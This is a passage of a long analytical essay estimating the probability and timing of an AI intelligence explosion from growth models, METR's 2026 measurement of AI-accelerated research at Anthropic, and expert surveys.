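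Times in this table are measured from the point when AI does all AI research. The equation doesn't give the date when that happens or the probability that it ever will.

### From an interval to 74 percent

For a single value of r, the model either predicts a singularity or doesn't, so a probability has to come from uncertainty about r. One estimate that Chan and colleagues cite has a 90 percent interval from 0.727 to 2.094, which covers both fading and explosive growth. Li and colleagues turned this interval into a full distribution by assuming that the logarithm of r is normally distributed.

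The middle of the distribution is the geometric mean of the two ends, about 1.23. On the logarithmic scale, r = 1 lies 0.65 standard deviations below this middle, and a bell curve has 74 percent of its area above such a point. So, on these assumptions, there is a 74 percent chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time from full automation to infinity is 17.3 months, with a 15 percent chance that it takes more than five years and a 7 percent chance that it takes more than ten. The match between the median and the nine doublings above is a coincidence.

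By this estimate, out of 100 futures in which AI takes over AI research, 63 have a blow-up within five years, 11 have a later one, and 26 have none.

Li and colleagues say repeatedly that these numbers are not forecasts. They chose the prior for illustration, and they warn that a correct calculation doesn't validate the prior or the interval. Their caution is justified because so much of the distribution lies close to 1 that small errors greatly change the chance that r is above 1. If r itself, rather than its logarithm, follows a bell curve with the same 90 percent interval, that chance rises from 74 to 84 percent. If every value in the original interval is a fifth too high, it falls to 53 percent.

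If r is 1.001, growth is technically explosive but takes more than five hundred years to blow up. Li and colleagues prove that when r can be just above 1, the average waiting time is infinite, even among futures in which an explosion is certain. Forecasters who give a date should therefore use the median.

Li and colleagues' main results concern a further source of uncertainty. Research advances through separate discoveries, which arrive at unpredictable times. They show that in their model, whether an explosion happens still depends only on whether r is above 1, but this randomness makes the date uncertain even for someone who knows r exactly. When r is 1.386, the spread of possible dates depends on how much each discovery contributes.

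| Improvement from each discovery | Average time to blow-up | Range with 90% probability | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | practically zero |
| 10 percent | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

If progress depends on a few large breakthroughs, an explosion is likely to take longer on average but is also more likely to come within the first year. Uncertainty about the date shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining, so a forecaster who is unsure by a factor of three at the start is still unsure by a factor of three when only weeks are left.

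### Ideas that get harder to find

Many critics think the distribution for r is centred in the wrong place. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that the hypothesis needs strong evidence because it requires growth to keep accelerating for a very long time. One of his main reasons for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures.

The standard evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020). It found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, took 18 times as much research effort by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled about four times while the number of components doubled more than twenty times. That makes r about 5, well above the threshold for an intelligence explosion despite the large rise in effort. For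 the American economy as a whole, the paper found that research effort had grown much faster than productivity, and its figures imply an r of about a third.

Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but an r of 5 is enough for an explosion and an r of a third is not. So Thorstad's premise can be true whether or not an explosion is possible, because β already includes it. He would need to show that AI software resembles the whole economy more than it resembles chips. He has some evidence for this, since in several fields computing power has had to grow exponentially to produce roughly linear gains in performance. Defenders of the explosion can reply with Walsh's point that the shape of a growth curve depends on the scale, but they then need another way to show that the gains are large enough to matter for research.

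In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam tries to measure the loop directly and estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If his measure is comparable to r, then r is between 0.1 and 0.2. The distribution of Li and colleagues gives values that low a probability of less than one in 100 million. Naam says he could well be wrong and that forecasters have often underestimated AI, but his estimate is careful enough that nobody who knows of it should be that sure it is mistaken. The interval from 0.727 to 2.094 covers the uncertainty within one method of estimating r, but not the disagreement about which method is right.

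The value of λ is suspicious too. In Ord's description of the standard theory, λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce multiplies its output by 2.6. Such a high figure could make sense if better software makes AI researchers cleverer as well as more numerous, which a head count would miss. But in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam finds that adding agents helps much less with hard problems than models of an explosion assume, and that the gains may even stop.

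The effect of a lower λ depends on whether β changes too. If AI copies work together less well than the human researchers in the historical data, so that λ is 1 while β stays at 1.01, then r drops to 0.99 and there is no explosion. If instead the historical r of 1.386 is right and only the split between λ and β is wrong, a λ of 1 makes β about 0.72, and the explosion still happens, roughly seven months later. Naam's evidence favours the lower r, but agents that struggle to solve one hard problem together might still run thousands of separate experiments well.

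### A shortage of chips

Even millions of AI researchers would need computers to test their ideas. The equation leaves out computing power because E includes only labour, and this omission could make r look much too high.

Suppose, for example, that the number of AI researchers has doubled once a year while software efficiency has doubled 1.4 times a year. That gives an r of 1.4. But laboratories were also buying chips. The total stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, or about 1.7 times a year, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. If researchers and chips contributed equally to the progress, total research input doubled about 1.36 times a year, and r is only 1.03. If AI then replaces the researchers while the number of chips stays the same, only half of the research input grows as the software improves, so the effective r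 is about 0.5 and progress slows.

The economists reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* cites past improvements in algorithms that made experiments and training runs more efficient. If the compute needed for an experiment halves each time software quality doubles, a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many experiments. Both parts of the research input then grow with A, and r rises back to 1.03.

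So people could settle the disagreement about chips by measuring whether the compute needed for a *useful* experiment falls as fast as the software improves. It might not if researchers can only learn what they need by testing ideas at the scale of the newest and largest models.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add feedback loops that the simple equation leaves out. Progress in one area of research helps another, and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks don't change this as long as task automation advances fast enough. Much of their critics' doubt is about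 whether it will.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, an earlier Forethought paper by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, holds the number of chips constant. It estimates that the average speed-up over one year could easily exceed threefold and might exceed tenfold, but would not reach thirtyfold without a new paradigm. Davidson and Houlden add that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". They also put the chance that progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump at about 60 percent.

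Their 60 percent and the 74 percent above give each other little support, because Davidson also co-wrote the Chan paper and both figures depend on the same small body of research into r. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees.

Physical limits are a less serious obstacle than they might appear. Everyone agrees that r must eventually fall below 1, because no program can be infinitely efficient. Davidson and Houlden think software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it gets close to the limit. On Chan's central values, the first 6 would take 18.9 of the 19 months, so a limit there would prevent the infinity but change little before it. A limit at a tenfold improvement would matter much more, because growth would stop after about a year,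 when the software was doubling only about two and a half times as fast as at the start.

### How short can a generation be?

Ord objects to the use of a differential equation, in which every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, developers have to train, test and deploy a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time*.

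If A starts at 1 and follows the equation dA/dt = A², with time in years, it reaches infinity after exactly one year. If the same rule is applied in yearly steps, so that each generation adds the square of the previous value to that value, A runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. It grows very fast but is finite at every date. A could reach infinity in a finite time only by going through infinitely many generations in that time, so the generations would have to become shorter without limit.

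Ord proves that this holds in general. When improvements come in steps, a finite-time singularity is possible only if the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the sum of the improvements grows without limit. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the first condition because they add up to 2, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit. If the generation times don't have a finite sum, no improvement in the systems, however large, can produce a finite-time singularity.

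Yudkowsky's scenario of ever-shorter doublings reaches infinite speed after four years. If nobody could design, train and test a new system in less than a month, the doublings would instead take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then one month each. The machines would be 64 times as fast as at the start by the end of the fourth year, and about 260,000 times as fast a year later.

In this example, the generation limit removes the infinity but not the intelligence explosion. Li and colleagues get a similar result when they add a fixed delay to their equation, since any delay prevents the blow-up. But with a delay of three months and an r of 1.386, the number of doublings achieved so far still doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run. With a delay of a year, it doubles about every 25 months.

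Ord also found equations without discrete steps in which growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. One is dA/dt = A × log A, which might apply if each researcher benefits a little from having more colleagues. He considers growth that is faster than exponential but finite the default once one takes generations into account. His argument is another reason to rule out a literal infinity, but it gives a forecaster little reason to lower her probability of an explosion unless she thinks generations will stay long. Estimates of the shortest possible training run would help her more than another estimate of r.

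On the other hand, A measures efficiency in these models, so they describe a growing number of researchers of the same ability. Real AI systems could also become more intelligent, and Ord suggests that leaving this out makes the models something like a lower bound. He adds that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

### When the model might be wrong

A forecaster who has read all this knows that the 74 percent depends on an equation that could be badly wrong. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain how to allow for that. If X is the event and M is the claim that the model is sound, then

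P(X) = P(X | M) × P(M) + P(X | not M) × P(not M)

Some arguments conclude that a disaster, such as a physics experiment destroying the Earth, is almost impossible. Suppose a calculation puts the chance at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake, and the chance of disaster if it does is one in a thousand. The possibility of a mistake then adds one in a million to the chance of disaster, a thousand times the calculated figure, so checking the argument matters far more than refining its result.

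The same formula works for probabilities that aren't tiny. Let X be an intelligence explosion after full automation of AI research. Suppose she gives the model, including the distribution for r, a 30 percent chance of being roughly right. She still needs a probability for X if the model is wrong. That might be 2 percent if she shares Walsh's view that a runaway is improbable, or 50 percent if she thinks there are many other ways for AI to speed up its own development.

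- With 2 percent: 0.3 × 0.74 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.24
- With 50 percent: 0.3 × 0.74 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.57

The whole difference between 24 and 57 percent comes from the second term, which the equation doesn't determine. Replacing the 74 percent with 84, as in the other version of the distribution, would add only 3 points to either answer. Trusting the model more would narrow the range, but the evidence so far doesn't justify much trust. The model's defenders don't yet know whether experiments get cheaper as software improves, and its best-known predecessor was off by a factor of more than three in 2020.

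A model's being wrong is no reason to choose the low estimate, because its errors can go in either direction. Von Foerster's formula underestimated the population before it overestimated it, and the equation for AI omits better chips and cleverer systems, which could speed up growth, as well as chip shortages, which could slow it. People who distrust a calculation often assign the leftover probability to "nothing happens" without noticing that this is also a forecast.

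If we assume that human-level AI can take over AI research, this result can replace one factor in Nielsen's formula, the chance of an explosion given human-level AI. His moderate range for that factor then changes from 20–80 percent to 24–57 percent. Davidson's reference classes gave human-level AI a 6–30 percent chance of arriving by 2100, so the chance that it arrives by then and leads to an explosion changes from 1–24 percent to 1–17 percent. The bottom of the range barely moves because the lowest estimates come mostly from doubt that anyone will build human-level AI this century, which no equation for r can address.

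## Would early signs be visible, and are there any now?

A forecaster might be able to learn from measurements whether AI is already speeding up AI research, though she can't learn this from the equations for that research. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. How much this report should change her estimate depends on how likely she would have been to hear it if no intelligence explosion were coming.

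### How far one sign should move an estimate

Suppose she assigns a 10 percent probability to an intelligence explosion being under way, meaning that the feedback already at work will grow into one. She then learns that AI progress has sped up, which she would expect in 90 percent of futures with an explosion and 30 percent of those without. Out of 100 futures, the speed-up appears in 9 of the 10 with an explosion and 27 of the 90 without, so her probability rises to 9/36, or 25 percent.

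That looks precise, but it depends heavily on her guess about false alarms.

| Futures without an explosion that show a speed-up anyway | Her new credence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 80% | 11% |

Nobody has a good estimate of this rate. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without setting off an intelligence explosion, so this kind of feedback doesn't always run away.

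A total can also grow faster each year even if none of its parts do. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share rose. For example, if a company with 90 percent of sales triples them every year and its only rival grows tenfold, their combined sales grow 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third.

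She could also easily count the same evidence twice. Two independent signs, each three times as likely with an explosion as without one, would raise her probability from 10 to 50 percent. But staff polls, counts of code and benchmark scores from one company all reflect heavy use of the same models, so after she counts one, the others add little.

### What an ideal observer could detect

Li and colleagues calculate how soon an ideal observer could distinguish an explosion from steady exponential growth. In their model, discoveries arrive at random times. Under steady growth the average wait for the next discovery stays the same, and in an explosion it shrinks by a fixed percentage each time. The observer records a set number of waits and then decides. To keep the chance of a false alarm and the chance of a missed explosion at 5 percent each, the observer needs roughly

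n = (12 × 1.645²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3)

discoveries. Here 1.645 is the value that cuts off the top 5 percent of a bell curve, and ℓ measures how much faster discoveries arrive after each one. It equals ε × ln(1 + h), where h is the improvement from one discovery, so h is 1 for a doubling.

The first few waits are almost useless, because chance affects them far more than the small change in the average does. But the gap between the two hypotheses widens with every discovery, so the evidence builds up roughly as the cube of their number. With Chan and colleagues' ε of 0.39 and a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, the formula gives these results, counted from the moment when AI does all AI research:

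| Improvement from each discovery | Discoveries needed | Average time to observe them | Average time left before the blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | about 130 | 7 months | 10 months |
| 10 percent | about 29 | 11 months | 6 months |
| Doubling | about 8 | 17 months | 2 months |

The formula works best when there are many small discoveries, so the last row is only a rough guide. Even so, if progress comes in large steps, we would not have proof until the explosion was nearly over.

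Even with that proof, the date would remain uncertain, and the uncertainty would be proportional to the time left. If each discovery doubles the quality of the software, the time left always averages 4.2 times the current doubling time, with a 90 percent chance of being between 2.1 and 7.1 times the doubling time. Li and colleagues use this to work out when a response has to begin. A measure that takes twelve months to set up has a 95 percent chance of being ready in time only if people start while the doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In Chan and colleagues' scenario, the doubling time begins at 4.5 months, so people would have to start before AI took over the research.

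Real observers have much less information than the ideal one, who sees every useful discovery as it arrives, knows the old pace, and knows exactly how fast the waits between discoveries would shrink in an explosion. Outsiders see papers, experiments and product releases. On 6 October 2026, for example, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. A day later the repository's maintainers withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Someone tracking discoveries could have counted 722, 719 or 372, and still not known how many would help anyone build better AI.

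The ideal observer also chooses between only two possibilities, but real growth could follow many other curves. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, local measurements can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. He imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after. If its growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would grow about 310-fold in a year, but the same three numbers also fit a curve that flattens in the fourth month.

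### Busier laboratories

Most public evidence concerns how much work AI does, not how fast research advances. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had earlier, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. By mid-August, OpenAI's coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every day a person worked. Li and colleagues point out that such figures don't measure effective research effort, and that OpenAI was also using more computing power.

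Anthropic's index of AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision is closer to what a forecaster wants to know. The share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, although Anthropic used its own models for the rating. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such a rapid rise is a reason to expect automation sooner, but it is little evidence about whether an explosion would follow, because the index would reach 100 percent under full automation either way.

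The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model judged themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't translate into an equal gain for the company. A 12-fold gain on some tasks is also compatible with a much smaller gain overall. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and doesn't help with the other half, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast.

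People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes an earlier METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is little evidence about 2026, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to discount self-reports. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a similar point about an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. On one straightforward reading, the claim means Anthropic would do just as well without any AI if its staff worked four times as fast. The author thinks a gain that large is very unlikely.

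Some results, however, are what one would expect if no explosion is coming. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Naam, who thinks the feedback loop is far too weak to sustain itself, sees no improvement in OpenAI's results on real research tasks. But agents could also fail to produce whole papers one or two years before an explosion, as long as they were speeding up the researchers writing them, so this evidence should lower a forecaster's estimate only a little.

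### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

To measure the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about fifteen people, and examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The staff would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

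The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on it at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

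METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80 percent of the present acceleration. AI alone would then raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one if the total increase is to 1.9 times, or to about 1.3 times if the total increase is to 1.4 times.

This attribution is the most important part of the report for a forecaster, because an acceleration with some other cause is weak evidence about feedback. When an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, jumped ahead of the trend, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the company might have used an unusual amount of computing power, in which case later models could fall back to a slower pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large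 part in late 2025. But 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that these causes can't explain why the acceleration has lasted so long.

Readers can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, cut the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

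There are reasons to trust METR's judgement anyway. It took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models, and it was willing to contradict the company. Anthropic's public risk report in August had put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible in a private version of the report, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold of two years of progress in one. However, a factor of 2 has no special significance in the growth equations, so a forecaster needn't care much whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2.03.

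She can allow for the missing evidence in her calculation. Suppose, as before, that AI really speeds up research in 90 percent of the futures with an explosion and 30 percent of those without. Suppose also that METR would report a speedup 90 percent of the time if there is one, and 20 percent of the time if there isn't, perhaps because the benchmarks are misleading. She should then expect such a report in 83 percent of the explosion futures and 41 percent of the others. The report would raise her credence from 10 percent to 18 percent, instead of to 25 percent.

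An update of about this size seems right to me. Better tools should speed up researchers whether or not an explosion follows, so the report is mainly evidence against the view that AI barely helps with AI research. That view was respectable until recently. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. Someone who already expected a doubling should update much less.

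### A second doubling of the pace

According to 80,000 Hours, the line showing Anthropic's scores over time became about twice as steep around October 2025. A single bend is consistent with a returns parameter below 1, where the push that better tools give research gradually fades, or above 1, where the line keeps getting steeper.

The growth equation gives a rough timetable for the second case. Under full automation, the pace of progress doubles each time half the time remaining until the blow-up passes. Chan and colleagues' central values put the blow-up 19 months away, so the pace would double after 9.5 months, again 4.8 months later, and again 2.4 months after that. Anthropic had not reached full automation in 2026. McCandlish reports METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The doublings should therefore come more slowly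 at first, though an explosion would still require them.

So a forecaster would learn much more from a second doubling than she did from the first. Suppose she puts the probability of an explosion at 25 percent, and thinks the pace will have doubled again by the end of 2028 in 80 percent of the futures with an explosion under way but in only 10 percent of the others. Her credence would rise to 73 percent if the pace doubles and fall to 7 percent if it doesn't. The doubling would count only if it came without a matching rise in researchers or computing power, and preferably on tasks that resemble real research more than benchmark questions do.

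METR saw no serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

People outside the companies might miss a second doubling. According to thezvi, someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The case for a steeper trend depends on internal models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. Tests also stop registering gains as models improve. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic became less confident in its August assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate in this way. Steady public scores are therefore weak evidence that progress isn't accelerating.

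Delays in public measurement make this worse. The bend in Anthropic's scores dates from about October 2025, but the public first saw an outside measurement of it thirteen months later. If each discovery brought a 10 percent improvement, even the ideal observer would have only about six months' warning.

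## What do experts say when they are asked?

People who survey AI researchers usually ask them when human-level AI will arrive, but a few also ask whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

### An even chance, three times in a row

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them how likely a short version of Good's argument was to be "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that within five years this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". The median answer was "41–60%" each time.

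*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports this result alongside two related questions. For these, respondents had to suppose that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the median answers, with the number of respondents in brackets.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
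| Technological progress is dramatically faster within 2 years | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| The same, within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| AI is vastly better than people within 2 years | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| The same, within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

In 2023, 2,778 people took the survey, but AI Impacts showed each of them only a random selection of the questions.

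The answers don't fit together well. If the chance of much faster progress is 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty, a straight line between the two gives 26 percent within five years. If the yearly risk of the first two years continues, the five-year figure is 43 percent. The two-year and thirty-year answers therefore suggest a five-year chance between 26 and 43 percent, which is mostly below the band that the median respondent chose for the argument itself.

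The wording explains part of the gap. A person who agrees with the argument accepts only that the loop *could* make progress ten times faster, and may still expect that it won't. The argument also starts from the point when AI is doing nearly all research, while the companion questions start from the point when machines can do every task, whether or not anyone uses them.

Median probabilities may not add up, even when each respondent's own probabilities do. Suppose one researcher gives an intelligence explosion a 40 percent chance in the first two years and no chance in the next three. A second gives it no chance in the first two years and a 40 percent chance in the next three, and a third gives it 5 percent in each period. The median is 5 percent for each period but 40 percent for all five years.

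Respondents also thought dramatically faster progress was more likely than machines vastly better than people. This fits Sandberg's route, through copies of a human-level program, better than Good's, but nobody knows how many respondents had any particular mechanism in mind. Grace and colleagues reasonably conclude that the median participant didn't expect a rapid acceleration but gave it substantial credence. The figure of 20 percent within two years is more useful to a forecaster than "41–60%" because it is about an event rather than the quality of an argument.

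The results hardly changed over seven years, even though AI advanced enormously. Researchers may have a settled view, or many may have no view, since people without one tend to choose the middle of the scale, which here is "41–60%". In 2023 only 10.3 percent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

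A more recent pilot study asked forecasters about acceleration without mentioning human-level AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says they estimated the probability that AI would soon compress six years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into two. The median was 20 percent among experts in forecasting AI and 8 percent among superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The estimate rose to 18 percent (presumably the superforecasters', since the experts were already at 20) for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) dates what appear to be the same forecasts to August 2025, more than a year before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. The threefold acceleration in this study is much smaller than the tenfold one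 in the AI Impacts question.

### Dates for human-level AI

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups, conducted in 2012 and 2013, about when machines will be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave such machines a 10 percent chance of existing by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. The median estimate that AI would then greatly surpass every human in most professions was 10 percent within two years of such machines existing and 75 percent within thirty.

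AI Impacts uses the stricter definition and asks when it will be feasible for machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Its combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The latest survey, described in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, went out in December 2024, but the results appeared only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date had become earlier again, moving to 2042. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s by early 2026.

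Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters about artificial general intelligence. It defined this as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If they do, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

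The experts' estimates imply a chance of roughly 40 percent by 2050, not 50 percent, because the 2050 date applies only to the futures in which the panel agrees by 2100. Those futures have an 80 percent chance, and the chance by 2050 is about half of that.

The panel also forecasts what its members will say, which can differ from what will happen. The institute had to correct an earlier report that presented one result as a 23 percent probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, as readers' comments on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* record. The average expert had actually predicted that 23 percent of panelists would say that progress most resembled the rapid scenario. An expert who is sure that progress will be slow can still expect a quarter of her colleagues to disagree.

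Estimating the chance of an intelligence explosion from any of these dates requires combining two answers. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, and a 20 percent chance that dramatically faster progress would follow within two years. If the second figure doesn't depend on the date, the chance of both is about 10 percent.

### Tasks, occupations and other wordings

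That 10 percent depends heavily on the word "task". AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the date for occupations was 2116, 69 years after the date for tasks, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the two dates ought to be close. In the latest survey, Portfolio gives 2098 for occupations, 56 years after the date for tasks.

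Grace and colleagues don't know why. Respondents may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or pictured employers replacing their staff, although they were instructed to consider only what was feasible. They also answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers before the general question, and these concrete cases may have made full automation seem harder. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in the "computer and mathematical" category, which is close to their own work.

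With the occupation figures, the chance of full automation by 2047 is between 10 percent (the figure for 2037) and 50 percent (the figure for 2116), probably near the low end of that range. The chance that an explosion follows within two years then drops from 10 percent to perhaps 3 or 4 percent.

Other changes in wording also affect the answers. Half the respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of doing every task, which put that point 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, which put it 34 years away. In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were far lower when people first saw example odds for rare events.

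Some of the variation comes from the analysis. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that AI Impacts has to use judgement both in fitting a curve to each person's three answers and in combining the curves. The choice of average can also matter a lot. In Müller and Bostrom's data, the median year for a 50 percent chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because a few respondents named dates centuries away and no answer could be early enough to offset them.

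Vague terms cause a similar problem. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers in October 2026, in which 26.2 percent said recursive self-improvement already exists and only 2.9 percent said it never will. The definition covered a system that helps create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. Someone who counts today's coding agents as an early case could agree that recursive self-improvement exists and still think the returns parameter is below 1 and no explosion will follow.

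The AI Impacts surveys use nearly the same questions each time and report the results for each framing, so a change between surveys is more trustworthy than any single date. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the one for occupations moved 48 years earlier. Even the wording of the tasks question that produced later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the 2022 survey's combined figure of 37 years. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner, even if she can't tell whether they expect it in 2042 or 2098. For the intelligence explosion, the companion questions are the closest thing to a second wording, and answers to both the main question and its companions have barely changed between surveys.

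### Who replies, and who gets the invitation

About 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, as did about 10 percent of those contacted for the latest survey. If researchers who find the explosion argument convincing were twice as likely to reply as those who don't, an even split among respondents would mean only a third of all researchers were convinced.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in the *FAQ* that a bias of this size is unlikely. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent finished, so hardly anyone left after learning the topic. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps 10 percent of non-respondents had declined because of their opinions. Even if all of that 10 percent were firm sceptics, and the other non-respondents resembled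 the people who replied, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the published answers, a shift that would hardly matter.

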